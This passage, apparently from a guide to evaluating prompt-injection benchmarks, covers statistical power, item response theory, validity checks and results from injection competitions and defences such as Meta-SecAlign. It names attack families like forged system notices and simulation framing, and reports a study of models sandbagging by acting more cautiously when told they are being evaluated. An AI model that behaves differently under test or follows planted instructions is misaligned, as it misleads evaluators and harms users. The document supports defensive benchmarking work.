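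Lowering the temperature to make the answers repeatable is a poor way to reduce variance. In one of Miller's examples, with one-word answers, setting the temperature to zero removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions. It can also shift the score. A model that chooses a harmful action 30% of the time at its normal setting may never choose it at temperature zero, in which case the benchmark will overstate the model's resistance in normal use.

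Before the team writes any probes, it can calculate how many it needs. The usual target is 80% *power*, meaning that a real gap of the stated size would show up as significant in 80% of repetitions. For two rates p₁ and p₂ and independent probes, the number per model is about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

This gives about 680 probes to detect the difference between 10% and 15%. A design effect of 3.5 raises the number to nearly 2,400 probes, or 400 scenarios. Pairing reduces it to about 72 scenarios if the differences between scenarios vary as much as in the first pattern for E and F. The planned number therefore depends heavily on this variation, which the team can only learn from a pilot, and a pilot of 50 scenarios gives a rough estimate. Halving the gap to be detected always quadruples the number of scenarios.

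A team that already has its probes can report the smallest gap it could reliably detect. With 50 scenarios and the same variation, that gap is about 6 percentage points at 80% power. If two models have ASRs of 8% and 11%, the team should say that the comparison is inconclusive instead of calling the models tied.

### No successful attacks

The formulas fail when no attack succeeds. If a model resists all 300 probes, the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) and every bootstrap result are zero, which wrongly implies that the model can't be broken.

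If 300 independent probes all fail, the team can rule out true success rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. At a true rate of 1%, the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99^300 ≈ 5%. For n independent probes with no successes, the upper limit is about 3/n, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 probes.

Shared scenarios weaken the claim further. With an effective sample of 86, the limit rises to about 3.4%. If all six probes in a scenario always succeeded or failed together, the 300 probes would count as only 50 independent probes, and the limit would be nearly 6%. A run with no successes can't be used to estimate the correlation, so the team has to use an estimate from other models or publish the more cautious figure.

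A count of zero successful probes also proves little in a comparison between models. If three probes succeed against another model and none against this one, the split is no more one-sided than three coin flips all landing the same way, which happens a quarter of the time.

### Putting a number on separation

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) try to summarise a benchmark's power to distinguish models in a single figure, the *signal-to-noise ratio*, which is signal divided by noise. They study tests that developers use while training a model. *Signal* is the largest gap between any two models' scores, divided by the models' mean score. *Noise* is how much a model's score fluctuates between the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of one training run, divided by that model's mean score.

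They checked whether the ratio predicts how well a ranking of small models holds for larger models trained on the same data. Across their benchmarks, the ratio correlated at 0.79 with the share of pairs that kept their order, while signal and noise separately correlated little with it. Making a test larger didn't always improve the ratio. For MMLU, a broad knowledge test, a selection of 16 subjects had a better ratio than the full set. Half of the 20 MMLU subjects with the most mislabelled questions were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

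The mailbox team can't calculate this noise, because companies that sell access to a model don't release its checkpoints. The team could instead use the variation between repeated runs or between bootstrap draws, though neither is the noise that Heineman and colleagues validated.

Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, need only the final scores. Their *discriminability score* is

(standard deviation of scores / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart).

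The paper rates a result above 0.4 as good and one below 0.2 as minimal. Dividing by the mean is meant to make different tests comparable, but it also raises the result for tests on which all models score low. In the paper's results, SuperGPQA gets 0.34 with scores from 9% to 40%, while ARC gets 0.11 with a wider range of 56% to 95%.

The discriminability score can be seriously misleading for attack success rates (ASRs), which are often close to zero. Suppose one of the 300 probes succeeds against each of four models and 12 succeed against a fifth. The score is about 0.9, higher than that of any of the 15 benchmarks in the study, even though the test can't tell four of the five models apart. If the team reports the share of attacks resisted instead, the same results score about 0.01. The 2-point threshold has the opposite effect when every ASR is near zero, because the score is zero if no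 two ASRs are more than 2 points apart, however many probes support the differences.

Heineman and colleagues' signal has the same weakness. It is about 3.4 when computed from those five models' ASRs and 0.04 when computed from their resistance. The signal-to-noise ratio is less affected because the noise is also divided by a mean, so the two divisions largely cancel. They don't cancel completely because each model's noise is divided by its own score. A model with a very low ASR can therefore inflate the noise, and an ASR of zero makes it undefined.

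*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a measure that avoids the division by taking the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles on a fixed 100-point scale. For the five models, this measure is about 0.02, whether the team counts successes or failures. A second measure counts the pairs of models that differ by more than 2% of the observed range. The five models' scores span less than 4 points, so the threshold would be less than a tenth of a point, which is smaller than the effect of a single probe.

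None of the measures based on final scores accounts for the number of probes used to compute those scores, so I would be wary of all of them for a small benchmark. The paired intervals already show whether the benchmark separates the models, and the team can report how many of its 45 pairs of models differ after Holm's correction. It can also rank the models in each bootstrap draw and report how often each pair keeps its order. Qian and colleagues use a similar check, the average agreement between rankings from repeated samples, to see whether a shortened test still gives stable results.

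### What a single probe contributes

Whatever summary the team uses, the separation comes from individual probes, and some contribute far more than others. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams, describes each probe with two numbers. For a model with resistance θ, the probability of resisting the probe is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

The *difficulty* b is the level of resistance at which a model has an even chance of resisting the probe. The *discrimination* a sets how sharply that chance rises around b. Software estimates a and b for every probe, and θ for every model, from the full table of results.

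A probe's information about a model's resistance, θ, is a²P(1 − P). The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information from the probes.

| Probe | Model at the probe's level (θ = b) | Model well above it (θ = b + 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp, a = 2 | Resists 50% of the time, information 1 | Resists 98% of the time, information 0.07 |
| Blunt, a = 0.5 | Resists 50% of the time, information 0.0625 | Resists 73% of the time, information 0.05 |

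When a probe's difficulty matches a model's resistance, one sharp probe gives as much information as 16 blunt ones. But on a model that is much too resistant for it, the sharp probe gives barely more information than a blunt one. This is why old attack texts stop separating new models, even if they once separated models very well.

The equation assumes that one kind of resistance explains all the results, and that the results of any two probes are unrelated once θ is known. Six probes that share a scenario break the second assumption, so the program will overstate the precision of its estimates unless it includes an effect for each scenario.

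### Short tests and unstable estimates

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted this equation to results from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth. None of them tests prompt injection, so the results are evidence about the method rather than about any particular set of attacks.

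They used the item estimates to build short tests and checked them on models left out of the fitting. On three of the benchmarks, about ten items chosen one at a time, based on the model's previous answers, predicted the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. This advantage soon faded as the tests grew longer, and with 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The headline saving of 97% to 99% therefore comes mostly from the benchmarks' redundancy, since ten random items give the same saving.

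Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, found a similar pattern on six benchmarks with 29 to 82 models each. On AIR-Bench 2024, six well-chosen items out of 5,694 produced a ranking of ten held-out models that had a correlation of 0.91 with the full test's ranking, compared with 0.73 for six random items. On HarmBench, random items did as well as chosen ones. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive method reached only 0.82 with 3,000.

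They also argue that θ can distinguish models whose raw scores are all close to perfect. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated θ ran from about 1.2 to 6.1. Much of this spread comes from the change of scale. The raw counts already show that a model that fails 43 of 1,000 items clearly differs from one that fails a single item. When one model fails one item and another fails three, the stretched scale makes the gap look bigger without adding evidence. The same applies to injection tests on which every model's ASR is near zero.

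For a small team, the more serious difficulty is estimating discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and fitted the same items again in the other. On average, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. When an item happens to divide the models perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, so its estimated discrimination, *a*, keeps growing. Many of the top-ranked items are therefore ones that separated the models by chance. When the researchers added *regularisation*, which pulls extreme estimates toward ordinary values unless the data strongly support them, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

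Those halves contained dozens of models. Testing ten models on 300 probes gives only 3,000 yes-or-no results from which to estimate 600 item parameters. If every probe were a coin flip, two or three of the 300 would still perfectly separate the more resistant models from the less resistant ones. Spagliardi and colleagues add that item estimates depend on which models are tested. They suggest running the whole benchmark when it is small or intended for a single use, which fits the mailbox team's situation well.

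### Models that behave differently when tested

With enough models, the same equation can reveal a misleading set of answers. A model that resists hard probes but fails easy ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total score looks normal. In exams, such patterns can indicate cheating or carelessness. A *person-fit* statistic measures how improbable the pattern is.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this on sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance but in their study meant making models look safer. A system prompt told the model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This instruction applied to every item, to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a certain phrase appeared. They set the detection threshold to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

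The person-fit statistic caught 90% of the runs with extra caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs with extra caution throughout, because a model that is more careful everywhere looks just like a safer model. Comparing the model's θ with an earlier estimate for the same model caught 84% of these runs, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of each kind of run. There were only about 30 runs of each kind, and the models were following an open instruction. A model trained to hide the change might be much harder to catch.

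For injection, the equivalent worry is that an assistant recognises the simulated mailbox and takes more care there. Ten models are too few to calibrate a person-fit test, but the team can look for a model that resists attacks that break most others and fails against attacks that most others resist. A 10% false alarm rate would flag one in ten models that behave the same outside the simulation, so an odd pattern is a reason to read the transcripts but doesn't establish that the model recognised the simulation.

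The team can also use its saved runs to check whether a provider has changed a model without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one hosted model's answers to a truthfulness test differed from those it gave two months earlier on 33.6% of the items, compared with the 2.0% they expected from resampling. Rerunning a few dozen probes before each new comparison is an easy precaution.

### What a team with ten models can do

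The team can learn a lot by counting how many of the ten models each probe broke. Only probes that broke some but not all of the models can separate them. The count is essentially an estimate of the probe's difficulty, which takes far less data to estimate than its discrimination. Even with about 170 models, one standard criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured equal discrimination for all items on seven of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks, although other tests rejected that assumption.

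For a rough check on discrimination, the team can compare each probe's results with the models' ASRs on the other 49 scenarios. Leaving out the probe's own scenario keeps related probes from inflating each other's apparent discrimination. The team should carefully read any probe that succeeds mainly against otherwise resistant models, since its success check may be wrong or its goal may be too hard for weaker models to carry out. Chance alone will produce a strongly reversed pattern in roughly 7 or 8 of 300 probes, so the team should drop a probe only after finding a fault in it. Regularised programs can miss reversed probes because the usual settings allow only positive values of a.

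Groups of probes give steadier results than single ones. Each attack family has 50 probes, enough to see whether, say, forged formatting separates the models better than social engineering does. A more formal compromise is a *mixed model*, which estimates an effect for each scenario but pulls the estimates toward the average, most strongly where there is little data. NIST demonstrates the method on 22 AI models and uses it to find unusually difficult questions. Its difficulty estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' own labels, so a team shouldn't rely on its guesses about which attacks are hard. The UK's AI Security Institute has built a related framework, HiBayES, for results with several levels, such as repeated runs within questions and questions within subjects.

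### Why probes that don't separate models may still belong

A benchmark has to describe risk as well as compare models, so probes that give the same result for all ten models can still be useful, even though removing them would sharpen the comparison and shorten the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drop such items before fitting, which is reasonable for studying differences within a fixed group of models.

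If all ten models resist all 50 obfuscated probes, removing those probes would leave the benchmark with no coverage of obfuscation, and an eleventh model with that weakness could get an excellent score. The ASRs would also change meaning. A model that fails 30 of the original 300 probes has an ASR of 10%, which would rise to 12% on the remaining 250. A probe that succeeds against every model also contributes nothing to the ranking, but its result may be the one the company most needs to know before release.

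Selecting for high discrimination can narrow a test in a less visible way, because probes that agree with the overall ranking get higher discrimination values. If models' scores on five families tend to rise and fall together and scenario framing exposes a different weakness, the framing probes will get low values however sharply they separate models on that weakness. The short test would then measure resistance to the five families more precisely but miss resistance to scenario framing.

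The team can use the full set for its published ASR and a smaller one for quick checks during development. Spagliardi and colleagues tried a useful safeguard for choosing a smaller set, picking items in turn from four levels of difficulty. On AIR-Bench, this lowered the correlation with the full ranking from 0.88 to 0.84 with six items and made almost no difference with 38. On the larger SafetyBench subset, it raised the correlation from 0.82 to 0.91. The mailbox team could apply the same idea to its grid by taking the two most informative probes for each pair of goal and attack family, which would give a short test of 60 probes covering all 30 pairs. It should choose the probes using half of its models and check the ranking on the other half.

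## Whether the benchmark measures resistance to injection or something else: correlations and known groups

If the mailbox team's ten models keep the same order however the team resamples the scenarios, the benchmark separates the models, but the order might have little to do with injection. A model could rank first because it is too weak to carry out the attackers' goals, because it is so cautious that it also refuses its own user's requests, or because it writes tool calls in a form that the harness fails to detect. These traits are all stable, so adding scenarios would only make the wrong ranking more precise. Item statistics wouldn't expose the problem either, because if general capability drives most of the scores, the probes that depend most on capability will have the highest discrimination.

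Psychologists can't observe a trait like anxiety directly, so they check a new test by comparing its results with those of other tests. The new test has *convergent validity* if its results agree with those of other tests of the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if they agree less with those of tests of different traits. A new anxiety questionnaire should rank people in much the same order as an established one, and in a rather different order from a vocabulary test.

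### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests use the same method. People who tend to tick "agree" whatever the statement will score high on two questionnaires about unrelated traits. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in a table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

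The mailbox team could build a small multitrait-multimethod matrix with two traits and two methods. The traits are resistance to injection and excessive caution, measured as the share of legitimate requests the assistant declines. The methods are the mailbox harness and a second harness with different tools and a different success check. The correlations below are invented.

| Mailbox injection score compared with | Sound test | Test dominated by its harness |
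|---|---|---|
| Injection score in the second harness (same trait, different method) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Caution score in the mailbox (different trait, same method) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Caution score in the second harness (different trait, different method) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In a sound test, the correlation in the top row is high, and clearly higher than the other two. In the right-hand column, the injection score correlates more strongly with another score from the same harness than with another measure of injection. This may be because some models handle the mailbox's tool format badly and do nothing, which makes them look both resistant and overcautious.

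### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families, grouped the benchmarks by the concept their makers set out to measure, and calculated a Spearman correlation for every pair of benchmarks. This correlation compares how two benchmarks rank the models, not the scores they give. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

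They dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four, the models' scores were too close. On the other four, three models ranked differently than they had in HELM, an earlier evaluation of the same models on the same questions. The cause seems to have been output format. In bAbI, one of these four, models were instructed to answer in a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items had two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on those items.

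Among the 48 that remained, capability tests of the same concept agreed consistently, but safety tests often didn't. Within refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs of tests had correlations near or below zero, so a model that does well on one bias test may rank anywhere on another. The capability tests had the opposite problem, since reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with one another. An analysis of individual items using item response theory broadly supported both results.

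Desai and colleagues then asked what makes two benchmarks agree. For the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a score format, such as multiple choice or free text scored by a language model. Sharing a format was a stronger predictor (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept (0.138).

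That comparison does not cleanly separate format from concept, because language models scored all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. When Desai and colleagues recorded format only as whether a language model did the scoring, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to about zero, as one would expect when the two overlap so closely. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, produced results more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of other refusal tests. This supports the idea that format matters, but it is only one benchmark, and choosing the safe answer from a list may take a different skill from declining a request. Campbell and Fiske's full design avoids this overlap by measuring every trait with every method.

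The evidence from bias tests is clearer. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed more closely than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks. If the mailbox team's six attack families rank the models alike, that is therefore only weak evidence that the benchmark measures resistance to injection, since all six share a harness and a success check. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme effect within a single topic. Models at the top of a multiple-choice test about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom when they had to complete a passage instead.

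### The relabelling test

Desai and colleagues also devised a test for whether a benchmark is mislabelled. They take its average absolute correlation with tests of the suspected concept and subtract its average absolute correlation with other tests of its official concept. A positive result favours relabelling the benchmark with the suspected concept.

They applied it to BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. One question mentions that a man and a woman often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias score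 when they release a model.

DecodingTrust-Fair, a second benchmark labeled as a bias test, also correlated more strongly with knowledge tests than with other bias tests, by 0.14. This result deserves slightly less confidence than the one for BBQ, because Desai and colleagues chose the comparison after seeing the same correlations, whereas earlier research had already raised the suspicion about BBQ. The test can also confirm a label. OR-Bench, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any capability concept Desai and colleagues tried.

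A team comparing two injection tests should keep the sign of the correlation between them. If the tests rank the models in opposite orders, the correlation is strong but negative, which means the tests disagree.

Desai and colleagues excluded all multi-turn benchmarks to save computing costs, so their evidence doesn't cover agent tests like AgentDojo. Weak agreement between tests also doesn't have to mean that a test is bad, because the concept being measured may have several parts. They give the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not go together. Resistance to injection could be similar: a model might ignore forged system messages but follow urgent pleas, in which case a test of one and a test of the other would disagree even if both were accurate. Comparing results for each attack family would show whether this explains the weak agreement.

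### Is it only general capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the earlier and narrower finding that many safety benchmarks largely track capability. They combined a dozen capability tests into one score for each model, using the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models, and correlated it with scores on each safety benchmark. ANLI, a language test written to fool older models, had a correlation of 0.82 with capability, compared with an average of 0.68 for the capability tests. Three sets of jailbreaks had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

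The scoring rule alone can create such a link. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, applied to the same questions. One correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and the other at 0.20. Anyone computing an ASR faces a similar choice between counting all probes and counting only those with achievable goals.

The link between capability and resistance to injection seems weak. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the correlation between ASR and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, was −0.31 across 13 models. Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 between ASR in *INFUSE* and scores on a broad knowledge test across 19 models. More capable models tended to be slightly more resistant in both studies, but the samples are small. By a standard approximation, −0.31 from 13 models is compatible with a true correlation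 anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports an earlier competition, found that attacks succeeded at substantially different rates against OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, although the two models were about equally capable.

A weak correlation with capability doesn't rule out that capability affects the scores, though. A stronger model may be better at recognising an attack, but also better at finishing the attacker's task once it has been fooled. If the two effects are about equal, the correlation is near zero even though capability affects every score. In *INFUSE*, models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher ASRs (a correlation of about 0.5), which hints at the second effect. For any one model, the length of the task made no difference, so longer exposure to the attack is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps models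 that give up early on the user's task also give up early on the attacker's.

Dividing by what the model can normally do helps separate the effects. *AgentPerturb* (2026), a general test of how well agents cope with disturbances, reports the share of its normal score that each model loses, so that a poor model doesn't look robust because it has little to lose. On one benchmark, this share still differed more than tenfold between two DeepSeek models that were one point apart in capability. The mailbox team can correlate ASR with capability twice, once over all probes and once over only the goals that every model can achieve. If the first correlation is strong and the second weak, the weaker models probably looked resistant because they couldn't achieve the other goals.

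### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

The team has to read another test's prompts before using it as a comparison, because the test's name may mislead. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the network company Cisco, tested 15 closed models in two ways. Each model received 2,006 single prompts, and the 15 models together faced 6,986 attacks within longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt. SC Media, a trade publication, described the conversations as prompt injection attacks.

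Most of Cisco's prompts seem to be requests for harmful or unwelcome content. The single prompts worked best for hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and the conversations have categories such as murder and bomb threats. Cisco labels some of its techniques "direct prompt injection" and others "jailbreak", but both kinds serve the same sort of request. The models also ran without the system prompt of a finished product, so there were mostly no developer's instructions for an attack to override, and no user was harmed by text that somebody else had planted. One category, prompt extraction, comes closer to injection. For the mailbox team, Cisco's results therefore mainly measure resistance to jailbreaks, which is a different property, and belong on the discriminant side of the comparison.

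The report is still useful on the subject of method. Its two kinds of attack ordered the models differently, as these ten show. (The other five, three Claude models and two small versions of GPT-5.4, all have multi-turn rates between 12% and 14%.)

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
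| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results are not a reliable guide to multi-turn ones. The rates do differ, and GPT-5.4's rises ninefold. But the difference in how the models rank comes largely from Amazon's three Nova models. The Spearman correlation between single-turn and multi-turn rates is 0.47 across all ten models and 0.86 without those three. The Nova models are weak against single prompts and comparatively strong in conversation, but because they are related, they are closer to one observation than to three. The two sets of attacks also appear to differ in content, so the number of turns may not explain the whole difference.

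### A procedure for a small team

The mailbox team can make the same comparisons with 10 to 20 models and four tests. It reverses scores where necessary so that a higher number always means more resistance, capability or caution.

| Test | A possible choice | Expected correlation with the mailbox score |
|---|---|---|
| The new benchmark | The 300 frozen probes | |
| Another injection test | *INFUSE*, scored by its checking programs | Clearly positive |
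| A capability test | GPQA Diamond | Weaker |
| An over-refusal test | OR-Bench | Weaker |

*INFUSE* suits this purpose because its code is public and its command-line agents are very different from an email assistant. Its ASRs, as scored by the judge, range from 3.2% to 41.9%, which is wide enough to show differences between models. Desai and colleagues have released their capability and over-refusal results for all 53 models, so a team that picks its models from that set only has to run the injection tests.

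OR-Bench measures caution about requests that sound harmful, so an assistant could pass it and still refuse every instruction that arrives by email. The team should therefore add a second caution score from its own control runs, the share of legitimate emailed instructions that the assistant fails to follow. This score would probably correlate somewhat with resistance, so the team should check whether that correlation is stronger than the one between resistance and other injection tests.

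How high the correlation between the two injection tests can be depends on how noisy they are. A test's *reliability* is the correlation it would have with an equally long version of itself, made from different scenarios. As a rough rule,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

Two tests of exactly the same property would correlate at only about 0.65 if their reliabilities were 0.6 and 0.7. The team can estimate its benchmark's reliability by comparing the rankings from two halves of its scenarios, though this estimate is somewhat low because each half is shorter than the full test.

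The small number of models matters even more. If 15 unrelated models give a correlation of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.9, and it is wider if some of the models come from the same developer. Desai and colleagues account for this with a cluster bootstrap over model families, and the team can similarly resample developers instead of scenarios. Fifteen models from ten developers are therefore more informative than fifteen from four.

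The team should calculate the difference between correlations within each bootstrap draw, instead of comparing two wide intervals by eye. The first difference is the correlation with *INFUSE* minus the absolute value of the correlation with capability, and the second uses caution in place of capability. If both differences are positive in almost all draws, the benchmark has passed a meaningful test. With 10 models, the intervals for these differences will most likely include zero, and the team should then report that the comparison was inconclusive.

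Finally, the team repeats the work with a second harness for its own scenarios. This harness keeps the users' tasks and the attackers' goals but changes the system prompt, the tool format and, where possible, the kind of success check. The team runs both the injection probes and the legitimate emailed instructions in both harnesses to fill in the small matrix from the start of this section. This step takes the most work, but it is the only one that can show whether the results reflect the models or the team's own software.

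### Known groups

Correlations require many models and produce vague results, whereas a *known-groups* test requires only two versions of one model and a good reason to expect one to do better. For example, a new French test should give higher scores to people who have lived in Paris for ten years than to beginners. The team writes down its prediction before running the test, because almost any result looks reasonable afterwards.

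The best-documented pair for injection is a model before and after training to resist it. *Meta-SecAlign* trains Llama models to prefer answers that ignore instructions planted in outside data, and releases the weights of an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter version. It also trains variants of the larger model, changing either where the practice attacks appeared or which model wrote the example answers. All the figures below are for versions of Llama 3.3 70B. SEP and TaskTracker are two more injection tests.

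| Version | SEP, ASR | InjecAgent, ASR | TaskTracker, ASR | AgentDojo, ASR | AgentDojo, benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection training | 99.7% | 53.8% | 19.6% | 14.7% | 59.8% |
| Full method | 4.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 84.5% |
| Example answers written by GPT-5 | 36.2% | 28.5% | 0.3% | 7.7% | 57.7% |
| Practice attacks only at the end of the data | 4.0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 15.5% |

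All four tests rank the untrained model last, as they should, but they differ in how much else they can detect. SEP and InjecAgent show a large gap between the full method and the version with answers from GPT-5, while TaskTracker shows almost none.

AgentDojo's ASR ranks the version in the bottom row as the safest of the four, but that version completes only 15.5% of ordinary tasks. It had learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, which for an agent is often the user's request, so it sometimes returned nothing. A known-groups test should therefore include a prediction about utility. The full method passes such a test because it has a low ASR and higher benign utility than the original model, so a general failure to complete tasks can't explain the low ASR.

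The prediction also has to account for the strength of the attacks. Adaptive attackers have broken Meta-SecAlign nearly every time, so with a very strong attacker, both versions might fail in almost every scenario, and even a good benchmark would show no difference between them.

The groups in a known-groups test can differ in their defences instead of their training. On a set of *INFUSE* cases chosen for their high ASR, adding warnings to the system prompt cut the average ASR from 58.2% to 14.3%, but also reduced utility by an amount that varied between models. Safety classifiers designed for chat left the ASR at about 44%. A strongly worded system prompt is therefore a reasonable choice for this test. A chat classifier is a poor choice because nobody could confidently predict how much it should help.

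The team can also plant a weakness for one run by adding a line to the system prompt that tells the assistant to treat anything formatted as a system notice as a message from the company's IT staff. If the breakdown by family is meaningful, the ASR should rise sharply for forged formatting and much less for the other families. The trained models can't provide this check.

Two more changes test whether the benchmark is measuring caution or competence instead of resistance to injection. Instructing the assistant to decline whenever in doubt makes it more cautious but no better at telling its user from an attacker. Its ASR will probably fall, but it should also follow a smaller share of legitimate emailed instructions, so reporting ASR alone would make the change look like an improvement. Cutting the limit from 20 steps to 6 makes the assistant less competent. The ASR over all probes should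 fall, while the ASR over goals it can still achieve within six steps should stay roughly the same.

All of these comparisons use the same model on the same 50 scenarios, so the paired methods described earlier apply and large effects will show up clearly. But a benchmark that separates a trained model from an untrained one may not be sensitive enough to rank two well-defended products.

### When to reject the benchmark

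The clearest reason to doubt that the benchmark measures resistance is a failed known-groups test. If a model trained against injection does no better than the original on fixed attacks, but other tests show a large difference between them, the benchmark isn't measuring resistance in any useful sense. Before drawing that conclusion, the team should check that the attacks reach the model and that neither version scores close to 0% or 100%. If the benchmark fails to detect only the planted weakness, the fault may lie in one attack family, and the team can rewrite that family and keep the rest.

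The team should also stop claiming that the benchmark measures resistance to injection if its score correlates more strongly with capability or caution than with another injection test, and the interval for the difference excludes zero in both harnesses. The probes may still be useful for measuring something else, just as BBQ's questions still test reasoning. If the result appears in only one harness, that harness is the likely cause.

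A ranking that changes completely with the harness is a reason to stop publishing rankings. It doesn't invalidate a particular product's ASR, because the company will ship one harness and wants to know how the assistant behaves in it.

Weak agreement with one other injection test is not enough reason to reject a benchmark, especially if the two cover different attack families or if either is noisy. A low correlation with capability is not enough reason to accept one either. Ren and colleagues point out that such a correlation is weak evidence of a benchmark's quality, since a list of random numbers would also have a low correlation with capability.

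## Evidence from public competitions and deployed systems

The mailbox team's checks so far all use attacks that the team wrote or commissioned, so they can't show how well the assistant will resist determined outsiders. Public competitions come closer to showing this because outsiders write the attacks. Tests of finished products also include the defences that users have.

### Attacks from 464 people

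The competition that produced the 0.5% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. The organisers hid the models' names so that nobody could choose a target by reputation.

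An ASR from a competition depends partly on who takes part. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the ASR, but a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. One person contributed all 63 near-identical versions of an attack that presents the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Together, these versions worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Several models might have appeared safer if that person had not taken part.

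The organisers then took 2,679 of the successful attacks, at most nine for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran them on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, none worked on Opus 4.5. (Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so the collection probably exaggerates how well attacks transfer.)

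Rerunning the attacks changed part of the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the most vulnerable model in the live competition, but in the rerun 45% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, or about 67. People had originally found roughly a third of those, and possibly more, on Opus 4.5 itself. Many attacks also failed when repeated on the same model they had originally succeeded against.

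### The benchmark made from a later round

Gray Swan, which runs the competition, held another round in early 2026 with 28 new scenarios. The resulting Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark has 1,130 distinct attacks, which were chosen because they transferred well between models. Anthropic used the benchmark in its system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). The last column below is calculated, and shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

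| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if equal and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

All three models resist attacks better over 15 attempts than the calculation predicts. The most likely explanation is that successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios, as they did for the invented Model B. For Opus 5, one weak scenario with a 5.3% chance of success per attempt and 27 scenarios that never break would give almost exactly 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% over 15.

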